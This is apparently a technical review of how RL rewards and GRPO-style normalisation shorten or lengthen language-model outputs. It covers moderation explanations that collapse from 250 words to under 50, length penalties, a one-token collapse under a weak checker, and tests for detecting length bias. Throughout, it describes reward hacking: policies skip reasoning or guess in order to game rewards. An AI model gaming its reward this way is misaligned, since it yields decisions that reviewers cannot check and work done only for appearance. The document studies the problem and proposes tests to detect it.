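A language model can moderate content by writing out its reasoning about whether a post or an account breaks a platform's rules, then giving a decision. A reward that checks only the decision gives no credit for the reasoning. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta with such a reward, and the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50.

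### Verdicts without reasons

The three tasks came from Meta's production data. The model received the moderation rules, the content and some account details, such as the name and follower count, with instructions to work through the rules step by step and then give a true-or-false verdict. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty, and the simplest reward depended only on whether the verdict matched the correct label.

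By the end, the model's outputs were very short or empty explanations followed by a verdict. Liu, Lu and colleagues call this reward hacking and write that performance soon plateaued, but they give no accuracy figures for before and after the explanations shrank. The closest comparison is on one task, where reinforcement learning raised the share of correct verdicts from 72% to 82% in a model first trained by imitation. They do not state which reward that run used or how long its explanations were.

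As the explanations got shorter during training, automatic judges found fewer factual errors in them. Liu, Lu and colleagues attribute this largely to the judges having fewer statements to check. They saw no improvement in how well the explanations matched the evidence.

To bring the reasoning back, the researchers added rewards for using the required format and for keeping the reasoning within a target length. A third reward came from a rubric, a list of checks on the reasoning itself, such as whether it correctly compared two profile pictures. The table shows the effect on one task. F1 combines precision and recall in flagging violations, and the brackets give the range of uncertainty.

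| Reward | F1, Qwen3 8B | F1, Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| The same, with target length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| The same, with target length and rubric | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The length reward helped one model but not the other, so longer reasoning does not reliably produce better verdicts. The rubric helped both, although all the ranges overlap. The rubric also marks individual steps, which gives the model information that the label lacks, so the gain does not prove that the collapse had lowered accuracy. On another task, where people had labelled the steps, the rubric raised a related measure of accuracy by 4% compared with rewarding only the verdict and format.

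The combined reward could also favor a wrong verdict over a correct one, because its four parts had equal weight. A correct verdict alone would earn 0.25, while a wrong verdict with a well-formatted explanation of the right length would earn 0.5, even with no points from the rubric.

### Gaming, or text that did no work

A correct verdict earned the same reward after 250 words as after five, so leaving out the explanation did not in itself raise the reward. In the medical answers, by contrast, deleting a doubtful claim could raise the score. Liu, Lu and colleagues describe the model as exploiting the reward by skipping straight to the verdict, but something other than a direct gain from leaving out the explanation must have made the text shorter.

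One possibility is that short outputs were right more often. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a similar collapse after about 70 training steps, on tasks where the correct label is a matter of judgement. A model that guessed the label directly improved faster than one that reasoned first, and training then suppressed the reasoning. Answering directly may often work better in classification. In *GenCLS++* (2025), a text classification study, models trained by imitation were most accurate on one dataset when they gave the label first. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) trains its image classifier without written reasoning by default, citing evidence that this can give better results, especially in small models.

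If verdicts stay as accurate without the explanation, training has removed text that was not needed to reach them. This is harmless if the platform wants only a verdict. But if a reviewer needs the reasons to check the decision, the output is no longer adequate, and the designers failed to reward something they wanted.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses two tests that could help settle the question. The first cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the model's answer changes. On some puzzles the answer hardly changed, so the model had in effect chosen it before writing any reasoning. The second gives the reasoning to a separate model and checks whether that model can recover the answer. The first test would show whether the verdicts depended on the 250-word moderation explanations, and the second would show whether the explanations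 were useful to a reader. Measuring accuracy on new cases at several points during the collapse would show whether it fell as the outputs got shorter. Liu, Lu and colleagues report none of these results.

### Dividing by length in GRPO

The other possibility is that the update rule favoured short text. A reward can treat all lengths equally while the formula that turns it into training updates does not. The usual version of GRPO averages over the tokens of each output, so if we ignore clipping (the limit on how much credit one change can earn), an output $o_i$ with $|o_i|$ tokens and advantage $\hat{A}_i$ contributes

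$$\frac{\hat{A}_i}{|o_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

to the update. Here $q$ is the prompt, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and each term in the sum is the change in those parameters that would make one token more probable. The terms add up to the change that would make the whole output more probable, so the weight on the whole output is $\hat{A}_i / |o_i|$. An advantage of +1 gives a weight of 0.01 for 100 tokens and 0.001 for 1,000.

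Suppose a group has a short and a long correct answer, and a short and a long wrong answer. In the last column, the divisor is a constant instead.

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token, divided by own length | Weight per token, divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
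| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Training reinforces the short correct answer and penalises the short wrong one ten times as strongly as it does the long ones. In this group the short answers' +0.01 and −0.01 cancel, so training doesn't push the average length up or down. The division matters when the text so far predicts whether the answer will be right. The policy can then learn to finish quickly when an answer is going well and to keep writing when it is going badly.

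Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* while studying the opposite problem, outputs that get longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, had produced steadily longer outputs during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. The paper argues that some of the growth may have come from wrong answers getting longer, because the added length diluted their penalty.

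Their fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of each output's length. It also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The constant is correct for maximising the average reward because an output's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, not their average.

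To test the repair, the researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Outputs grew longer with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. After the reward began to level off, they kept growing with GRPO, but their growth stayed limited with Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was no lower. Because the repair changed two things at once, this comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

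Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source PPO programs and found the same division by length in all of them, although the PPO formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every training text has the same fixed length.

### Disagreement about the repair

*Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO lengthens outputs only when correct outputs are longer than wrong ones. The argument assumes that every token receives the full advantage of its output, so each output contributes a push towards longer text proportional to $\hat{A}_i |o_i|$. Since the advantages in a group add up to zero, the total is positive only if the correct outputs are longer on average. But the original GRPO rule divides by each output's length, which reduces each term to $\hat{A}_i$ and makes the total always zero. The argument therefore fits the repaired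 rule, which omits this division, better than the original. It also measures only the group's total push, so it would not detect a policy that shortened its correct answers and lengthened its wrong ones.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong outputs tended to be longer than correct ones when a small Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO's averaging. This could happen even if the averaging introduced no bias, because difficult questions tend to produce both long attempts and mistakes.

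Practical advice on length bias is sometimes the opposite of the fix. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends averaging within each output so that long and short outputs have equal influence, and presents this as a cure for the bias that Dr. GRPO was built to remove. But that average makes each token of a long output count for less, and Liu, Chen and colleagues removed it in Dr. GRPO. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing it makes the updates noisier.

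### One ratio for the whole output

A newer method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), kept the division in a less visible form. Training usually makes several updates from one batch of outputs, so the policy soon differs from the version that wrote them. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces these token ratios, $\rho_{i,1}, \rho_{i,2}, \dots$, with a single ratio for the whole output, their geometric mean:

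$$s_i = \big( \rho_{i,1} \cdot \rho_{i,2} \cdots \rho_{i,|o_i|} \big)^{1/|o_i|}$$

The exponent keeps the ratio in a similar range for short and long outputs. Without it, changes in a few tokens could make the ratio vary widely. However, the logarithm of $s_i$ is an average over tokens, so the factor $1/|o_i|$ reappears in the update, as *HISPO* (2026) shows.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that this can make outputs collapse in length. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, on questions about charts, diagrams and other scientific material. Its outputs grew longer with GRPO but shrank sharply with GSPO, although the training was otherwise the same.

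They attribute the difference to clipping, in which GSPO drops an output from the update once its ratio has moved too far from 1 in the direction that training is pushing it. In their experiments, the ratio of a correct output could rise by 0.25%, while the ratio of a wrong one could fall by only 0.20%, so wrong outputs reached the limit sooner. The remaining updates came mostly from correct outputs, for which dividing by length favours short text, without the wrong outputs that would have balanced them. This explanation is plausible, but Liu, Yin and colleagues do not report a run with equal limits, which would test it directly.

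They also claim that high accuracy makes outputs shorter and low accuracy makes them longer, but this does not follow from the division alone. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so correct and wrong answers carry equal total weight whether two or six of eight answers are correct. Accuracy could make one side outweigh the other only through something else, such as clipping.

Their fix, LUSPO, multiplies each output's loss by the output's length, which cancels the division. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with LUSPO averaged 3,940 tokens per output on text problems and had an average score of 41.3 on four mathematics tests. With GSPO, it averaged 2,611 tokens and scored 37.3. Liu, Yin and colleagues take faster growth in length as a sign of greater ability, an inference that Liu, Chen and colleagues had warned against.

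Removing the same factor thus limited length in one study and increased it in the other, but the studies had different starting points. With GRPO, wrong answers were getting longer, while GSPO's updates came mainly from correct answers, if the clipping explanation is right.

The training questions also affected output length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added mathematics problems that needed more reasoning, the outputs of the model trained with GSPO grew longer instead of collapsing. The table shows the average score on six visual reasoning tests, which was 39.2 before training.

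| Training questions | Length with GSPO | Score with GSPO | Score with LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual questions only | Collapsed | 43.6 | 45.6 |
| Visual questions and mathematics | Grew | 43.6 | 45.9 |

GSPO scored the same with and without the collapse. GRPO, whose outputs grew on the visual questions, scored only slightly higher, at 44.0. Much of the lost text may therefore have contributed little to these answers. The comparison is imperfect because the added problems changed what the model learned as well as how much it wrote.

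LUSPO may not remove every effect of length, because it keeps GSPO's ratio, $s_i$. If every token becomes 0.1% more probable, a 100-token output becomes about 1.1 times as probable and a 1,000-token output about 2.7 times, but $s_i$ is 1.001 for both. *VESPO* (2026) objects that GSPO therefore gives the same correction to a short output whose probability has changed a little and a long one whose probability has changed a lot.

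In the moderation experiment, Liu, Lu and colleagues normalised by sequence, citing GSPO, to reduce length bias. If they used GSPO's ratio, they may have introduced a bias towards short text. Their printed formula omits the exponent $1/|o_i|$, so it is unclear which version they ran. Repeating the training with a constant in place of each output's length would test whether this bias shortened the explanations. If they still shrank, the likely cause would be the task and its reward.

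### A collapse to one token

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, recorded a more extreme collapse that neither explanation clearly covers. They asked whether cheap language models can serve as checkers in GRPO training. Each medical question came with a list of criteria, weighted positively for good content and negatively for faults, and the checker decided which ones an answer met. The reward was the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights.

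In one run, the policy was Qwen3 1.7B and the checker was a larger language model, LFM2 24B. The average answer length fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. The policy's score on a mixed set of questions, judged by three stronger models, fell from 0.29 before training to 0.03 at the end.

LFM2 24B was the least reliable of the 12 checkers in the study. It agreed with the stronger models on only about half of the criteria, and its verdicts barely correlated with theirs. Suppose a checker accepts each criterion with probability 0.55 regardless of the answer, and a question has positive weights totalling 20 and negative weights totalling −8. The expected reward is then 0.55 × (20 − 8) / 20 = 0.33, whether the answer is complete or a single token. An accurate checker would normally give the single token a reward of 0.

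A random checker therefore removes the reason to write a good answer but does not make a short one more rewarding. Either LFM2 24B scored short replies higher, or chance differences in reward pushed the small model towards them and training had no KL penalty to pull it back. Scoring a sample of one-token replies with LFM2 24B would help show which happened. Plesner and colleagues ran no dedicated test for reward hacking and do not explain the collapse.

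An unreliable checker does not always have this effect. Qwen3 8B, trained on the same medical task with LFM2 24B as its checker, ended at 0.34, about where it had started (0.33). Training can also fail with a more reliable checker. Qwen3 8B, used as the checker, agreed with the stronger models on about three quarters of the criteria, yet policies of all three sizes ended well below their starting scores. Plesner and colleagues could not find the cause of this decline either.

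On financial and legal questions, the outputs grew instead. Before training, Qwen3 8B's answers averaged about 2,400 tokens on finance and 1,900 on law. By the end, they averaged about 4,900 on both, close to the cap of 5,000. Answers grew with every checker, including LFM2 24B on finance. At the end of training, the cap cut off 35% to 96% of answers, depending on the run.

The slightly different reward formula for these questions cannot explain the opposite direction, because it only shifts and rescales all the rewards for a question equally, which GRPO's scaling cancels. The questions, the criteria and the size of the policy may all have mattered. Criteria that give credit for including particular points can reward longer answers, as they did in Ryu and colleagues' experiments with checklists. Plesner and colleagues write that they cannot tell useful detail from padding in these answers.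 They also ran no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so it is unknown whether the small model would collapse to one token again.

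## Rewards that pay for short reasoning on purpose

Developers sometimes shorten a model's reasoning on purpose by adding a length penalty to the reward. A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, before it gives an answer. If the reward depends only on correctness, a correct solution of 2,000 tokens earns as much as one of 50. A length penalty gives the 50-token solution a higher reward, which is useful if short solutions are correct just as often. If they are correct less often, the policy may still earn more reward overall by writing short solutions and making more mistakes.

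### The cost of long reasoning

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, justify a length penalty mainly by the computing cost of long outputs. Every token takes computing time, and part of the work grows with the square of the output's length. Users also wait longer. When they asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, "How much is 1+1?", the model wrote more than a page before answering.

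Much of the extra text adds nothing. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) counted the steps in the same model's solutions to AIME problems. Correct solutions averaged 245 steps and wrong ones 736. Wrong solutions also used words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" 361 times on average, compared with 85 times in correct ones. Harder problems need more steps, which explains some of the difference. But after the researchers trained the model with a length limit, its wrong solutions averaged 131 steps and its accuracy was no lower.

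### Forms of length penalty

Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\ell$ be the length of the output. The simplest penalty subtracts a charge for length from every answer, right or wrong:

$$r = c - \lambda \ell$$

*Just Enough Thinking* (2025) makes the charge smaller on hard problems. If $s$ is the share of the policy's attempts at a problem that are correct, and $G$ is the number of attempts, the reward is

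$$r = c - \beta\, \ell\, \max(s, 1/G)$$

Arora and Zanette charge only correct answers:

$$r = c\left(1 - \alpha\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of the correct answers to the same problem, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct answer of average length earns $1 - \alpha/2$, and even a very long one earns at least $1 - \alpha$. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length.

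Other penalties use a target length. One is L1-Exact, which Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. It subtracts $\lambda\,|\ell - \ell_T|$ for a target length $\ell_T$. An answer that falls short of the target loses as much as one that exceeds it by the same amount, so a quick guess gains nothing unless the target is short. However, a policy can reduce its penalty by padding an answer that is shorter than the target. *LACONIC* (2026) sets a token budget and adjusts the weight of the penalty during training to keep the average length near it. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the median length of the correct answers to a problem as the target. It penalises only the excess, and puts most of the penalty on the steps that matter least.

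A penalty can also start only near the maximum length. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, adds the following term to the reward, where $\ell_T$ is the limit and $\ell_C$ the width of a buffer below it:

$$\begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le \ell_T - \ell_C \\ \dfrac{\ell_T - \ell_C - \ell}{\ell_C} & \ell_T - \ell_C < \ell \le \ell_T \\ -1 & \ell > \ell_T \end{cases}$$

With a limit of 16,000 tokens and a buffer of 4,000, a 14,000-token answer loses 0.5 and a 12,000-token answer loses nothing. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a similar buffer but weakens the penalty for correct answers to hard problems. Truncation is cruder and gives a reward of 0 to any answer that exceeds the limit.

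### When a guess earns more

Suppose long reasoning solves a problem 80% of the time and has a relative length of 1, while a quick guess is right 40% of the time and has a length of 0.1. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the trainer subtracts 0.5 times the length, long reasoning earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30 on average and guessing earns 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35, so training favors guessing and accuracy halves. If the trainer instead multiplies the reward for a correct answer by (1 − 0.5 × length), reasoning earns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and guessing earns 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, so training slightly favors reasoning.

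More generally, let long reasoning succeed with probability $p$ at length $\ell$, and a guess with probability $q$ at length $m$. Guessing earns more when the penalty's weight $\lambda$ exceeds a threshold:

$$\lambda > \frac{p - q}{\ell - m} \;\;\text{(every answer charged)}, \qquad \lambda > \frac{p - q}{p\ell - qm} \;\;\text{(correct answers charged)}$$

The table gives these thresholds for three problems, using the same two lengths. The last column assumes a penalty scaled by the solve rate, as in *Just Enough Thinking*, and a policy that normally reasons at length.

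| Success rate: reasoning / guess | Every answer charged | Correct answers charged | Scaled by solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 40% | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 80% / 70% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10% / 1% | 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The forms differ most on the hard problem in the last row. If every answer is penalized by 0.2 times its length, reasoning loses 0.2 and gains only 0.1 on average, so an immediate wrong answer scores higher. If only correct answers are penalized, giving up scores 0 and can never beat reasoning that sometimes succeeds.

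When a guess is nearly as good as long reasoning, a low weight on length is enough for all three forms to favour guessing. That may be what the developer wants, since guessing saves 90% of the tokens and loses ten points of accuracy. Subtracting 0.5 times the length means accepting a loss of up to 45 points for the same saving. Guessing counts as gaming in the first example because few developers would knowingly accept that exchange.

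In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B on grade-school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token whether or not the answer was correct. Within 50 steps, the average solution on the GSM8K test shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By this formula, the average reward on those problems rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209. If the penalty had applied only to correct answers, and those answers had been of average length, the average reward would have fallen from 0.33 to 0.30.

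### Arora and Zanette's results

Arora and Zanette trained two reasoning models, the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, on 3,200 mathematics problems for 100 steps. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.4 and tested the models on GSM8K, the harder MATH500, and AIME 2024.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the larger model used 30% fewer tokens on MATH500 (about 2,800 instead of 4,000) and lost 1% in accuracy. It used about half as many tokens on GSM8K at similar accuracy, and 16% fewer on AIME at slightly higher accuracy. With $\alpha = 0.2$, its AIME solutions fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and accuracy dropped by 2%, less than one of the 30 problems. Accuracy fell further at the highest setting, 0.4, and Arora and Zanette suspect this was because length fell too fast for the model to adapt.

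The penalty accounts for only part of these savings, because outputs on MATH500 and AIME also got shorter with $\alpha = 0$. Compared with that run, the policy trained with $\alpha = 0.2$ used 22% fewer tokens on AIME and 77% fewer on GSM8K, which requires the least reasoning.

The researchers also prove that the best policy under their reward is still perfectly accurate, assuming that the model can learn to answer every problem correctly with certainty. This holds because even the longest correct answer earns more than any wrong one. A real model often has to choose between reasoning that may fail and a guess that may succeed, as in the example above, and the proof does not cover that choice. Even then, a guess can earn more only if it succeeds more than $1 - \alpha$ times as often as long reasoning, because a long correct answer earns at least $1 - \alpha$ and a short one at most 1. With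 $\alpha = 0.1$ that means more than 90% as often, and with $\alpha = 0.4$ more than 60%.

### Adding and multiplying

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. When they added a length term to the reward, task reward fell at every weight they tried, because training quickly cut length at the expense of the task. When they multiplied the task reward by a length factor, task reward kept rising. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, uses

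$$r = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\, \ell / \bar{\ell}}$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\bar{\ell}$ the average length of the answers in the group. At their chosen value of $\alpha = 0.33$, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75 and one twice as long earns 0.60.

Li and colleagues show that, when answers are simply right or wrong, multiplying the reward by a length penalty is equivalent to applying the penalty only to correct answers. The key property of a length penalty is therefore whether it lets a wrong answer earn more by being short. Multiplying also helps when a reward model gives graded scores, because no answer is then simply "correct". When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on chat with a reward model, plain GRPO raised its score on one benchmark from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the length of its answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the multiplicative penalty, the score reached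 92.8 at 1,178 tokens.

The table shows their accuracy figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in percent, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The last row is for the model that Liu, Dong and colleagues trained with truncation at 4,000 tokens.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 (13,213) | 39.4 (14,032) | 92.1 (3,994) |
| GRPO without a penalty | 57.1 (11,079) | 44.7 (12,540) | 92.1 (5,006) |
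| Multiplicative penalty | 60.1 (7,923) | 46.9 (8,582) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| Truncation | 49.5 (3,272) | 35.6 (3,288) | 93.2 (1,650) |

Much of the improvement over the untrained model comes from reinforcement learning itself, as the second row shows, but the penalty shortened the solutions without losing any of that improvement. On code, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the same penalty scored less than one point below plain GRPO and used 31% to 56% fewer tokens. With a penalty weight of $\alpha = 1$, however, answers became much shorter and most of the gain in accuracy disappeared.

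### Small penalties with large effects

A length penalty with a low weight can still have a strong effect in GRPO, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Arora and Zanette left this division out. They point out that if all answers in a group are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between $1 - \alpha$ and 1, the shortest answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{3}$ whatever the value of $\alpha$. When they restored the division as a test, length and accuracy both dropped sharply.

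The same division can make a length penalty discourage correct answers. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), the penalty changes a correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17, so training makes that answer less probable. Some of this is unavoidable, because if every answer in a group is correct, any length penalty must push some of them below the group's average.

Li and colleagues retested Arora and Zanette's penalty on the 1.5-billion-parameter model for 800 steps. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 83.9% to 76.0% with $\alpha = 0.01$ and to 60.5% with $\alpha = 0.2$. One of these models, when asked to rotate the complex number $7 + 2i$ by 90 degrees, wrote a single faulty line and answered $-2i$ instead of $-2 + 7i$. But accuracy on the much harder AIME 2024 rose from 30.0% to about 41%, as it did with plain GRPO.

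Li and colleagues blame the division by the standard deviation of lengths. When a model's correct answers to an easy problem are all about equally long, one extra token counts as a large deviation. But the sigmoid limits the resulting difference in reward to $\alpha$, which was only 0.01 in the milder run. GRPO's standard advantages, which Li and colleagues used and Arora and Zanette had warned against, probably magnified that difference. The retest is therefore better evidence about the penalty combined with those advantages than about the penalty alone.

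In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with different length rewards and standard GRPO. $L$ is the maximum length, 8,192 tokens. The results are for MATH-500 after 1,200 steps (1,000 for the run without a length term).

| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| $c$ | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| $c - 0.3\,\ell/L$ | 68.0% | 561 |
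| $c + 0.3\,c\,(1 - \ell/L)$, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| The same, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Bonus for correct answers, adjusted during training | 88.4% | 2,134 |

With the subtracted penalty, the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 also fell from 30% to zero. It kept its accuracy when the reward depended only on correctness, unlike the models in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, which stopped reasoning even without a length penalty.

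With the subtracted penalty, this collapse did not increase the reward. Applied to the MATH-500 results, the formula gives an average reward of about 0.68 before training, 0.75 at step 400 (with 86.8% accuracy and 3,279 tokens), and 0.66 after the collapse. These are estimates from test problems, but they suggest that training went past a better policy, whereas the Llama model earned a higher reward by getting worse.

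Lee and colleagues trace the overshoot to groups in which every answer is wrong. The rewards in these groups differ only because of length, so dividing by their spread cancels the penalty's weight, as it can cancel the weight of a medical checker. A weight of 0.003 has the same effect as one of 0.3. The advantages in these groups stay bounded as the lengths converge, because the differences between the lengths shrink along with their spread. Lee and colleagues mistakenly claim that the advantages grow without limit.

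They report that all eight rewards with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers led to collapse. The formula they print for some of these runs would penalise short wrong answers instead of long ones, so the clearest case is the subtracted penalty in the table. Penalising only correct answers avoids the problem in all-wrong groups but not in all-correct ones, which may be why one of the two runs with a fixed bonus also collapsed. Their remedy lowers the bonus whenever accuracy drops and measures length against a budget that follows the recent average. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an earlier method, Short-RL, that switches the penalty off when accuracy falls.

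Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that poor optimisation, not the design of the penalty, causes most losses in accuracy. They used plain truncation at 4,000 tokens. At the start, all 16 answers earned 0 on nearly half the problems, many for running over the limit, so those problems gave no signal. They discarded problems on which every answer earned the same reward, computed the standard deviation over the whole batch instead of each group, and loosened the clipping that had held back rare words such as "Wait". On their five tests, the average length of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers fell by 69%, from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose on every test, by between 0.2 and 4.1 points.

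This is broadly consistent with the other results because truncation avoids the worst feature of a subtracted penalty, which is that wrong answers earn credit for being short. Truncation can still force the model to guess when a problem needs more tokens than the limit allows.

### Which problems lose accuracy

Models can usually reason much less on easy problems without losing accuracy. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model could cut its reasoning on GSM8K by 90% and still answer correctly, but that accuracy collapses once answers become too short for the model's ability. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared shorter and longer answers to the same questions, without any training. Length hardly mattered on questions the model found easy or almost never solved. On questions it solved some of the time, accuracy was highest at or slightly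 below the average length of a correct answer, and fell when answers were shorter or longer than that.

Evidence that penalties harm only hard problems is mixed. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that truncation left AIME 2024 accuracy unchanged (55.4% before, 55.6% after). Li and colleagues tested the same trained model and found losses of three to four points on both years' AIME problems, with gains on easier tests. When Liu, Dong and colleagues applied their method to a stronger model, Nemotron-8B, AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, although three of the other four tests improved slightly. They recovered the loss by scaling down the largest quarter of the parameter changes and adding only those to the original model. The resulting model's outputs were still 46% shorter than before training.

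With Lee and colleagues' adjusted bonus, accuracy fell only on the hardest of MATH-500's five levels, from 78.4% to 74.6%. The same model improved from 76.4% to 78.1% on MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult problems, so the drop may be due to chance.

Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares models trained with several length penalties at different strengths and finds that accuracy often peaks at an intermediate length. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of AIME 2024 problems at about 6,600 tokens with the penalty from *Just Enough Thinking*, and 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens without a penalty. For Qwen3-1.7B, though, the run without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised run.

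The study also found that the most common answer among many samples was right on more problems as outputs grew longer. This held even where the accuracy of single samples had stopped rising, because their answers varied more widely around the most common one. A developer who uses the most common of many answers may therefore want longer reasoning than one who uses a single answer.

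## How to detect a length bias

A fall in average length can have different causes. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trained a model to answer health questions, using rewards based on lists of criteria. Its answers averaged 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model. The researchers had measured length to check for padding, and they warn that shorter answers do not rule out other shortcuts. A developer can narrow down the explanations with a series of tests. The first tests need only the reward and some sample texts, so they can be run before any training.

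### Scoring degenerate outputs

The easiest test is to score outputs that nobody would want. For a few dozen prompts with known good answers, the developer scores the good answer, an empty string, a polite phrase, the first third of the good answer, and the good answer without its hardest part. If any of the last four scores as high as the good answer, the model can learn to exploit the reward during training.

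Scoring the empty string shows what the software does when there is nothing to check, such as when it averages over zero claims. The polite phrase catches rewards that only penalize errors, like the process reward models that gave "Thank you." a high score. The truncated answer tests whether the reward penalizes unfinished text. Deleting the hardest part of an answer is the most demanding test because everything that remains is good, so the score will drop only if the reward measures coverage. Someone has to confirm that the reader needed the deleted part, because otherwise an equal score is correct.

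Comparing these degenerate outputs only with good answers is too lenient, because a policy can rarely write a good answer early in training. Under Sijwali and Saha's reward for code, an empty file earned less than a full solution but more than a serious attempt that crashed. The test should therefore include flawed attempts from the untrained policy. It should also use the whole training formula, by calculating each degenerate output's advantage in a group with ordinary ones, because the one-step mathematical solutions benefited from the baseline, not from the reward itself.

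Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, ran a simple version of this test. Two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. They gave an empty answer sheet zero in all 432 gradings and a sheet of official answers an average of 99% of full marks. These two extremes don't show whether a good answer would lose marks for a missing part. When Lin removed both the grading criteria and the official answers for 12 of the questions, scores for the same work rose by 7.4% of full marks, and agreement between the graders fell sharply.

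A reward can pass all these tests and still fail in training. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) tried 50 rewards for grade-school mathematics. One gave a correct answer 5 extra points if its reasoning was at most 30 words, and fewer if it was longer. As described, this reward gives no bonus to short wrong answers, so testing it on them would have found no fault. After 500 training steps, the model wrote almost no reasoning and got 1,270 of 1,319 test questions wrong. The researchers suggest that the bonus for shortness took over before the model had learned to solve the problems.

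### Correlation within each prompt

The next step is to sample many outputs for each prompt and correlate reward with length within each prompt. A negative correlation means that shorter outputs tended to score higher. Pooling the prompts can hide or reverse this correlation, as in these invented numbers for two biographical questions.

| Question | Lengths in words | Rewards | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
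| Obscure person (hard) | 50, 100, 150 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | −1.00 |
| Famous person (easy) | 250, 300, 350 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | −1.00 |
| Both, pooled | | | +0.76 |

The shortest answer to each question scores highest, but the pooled correlation is positive because the model's answers about the famous person are longer and more accurate. If the famous person's three rewards were each 0.43 lower, the pooled correlation would be about zero.

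*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of only 0.18 between length and flattery score across 1,200 responses. Within categories of prompt, the correlation ranged from 0.55, where users appealed to authority, to −0.16, where users wanted praise and the most flattering replies were short and effusive.

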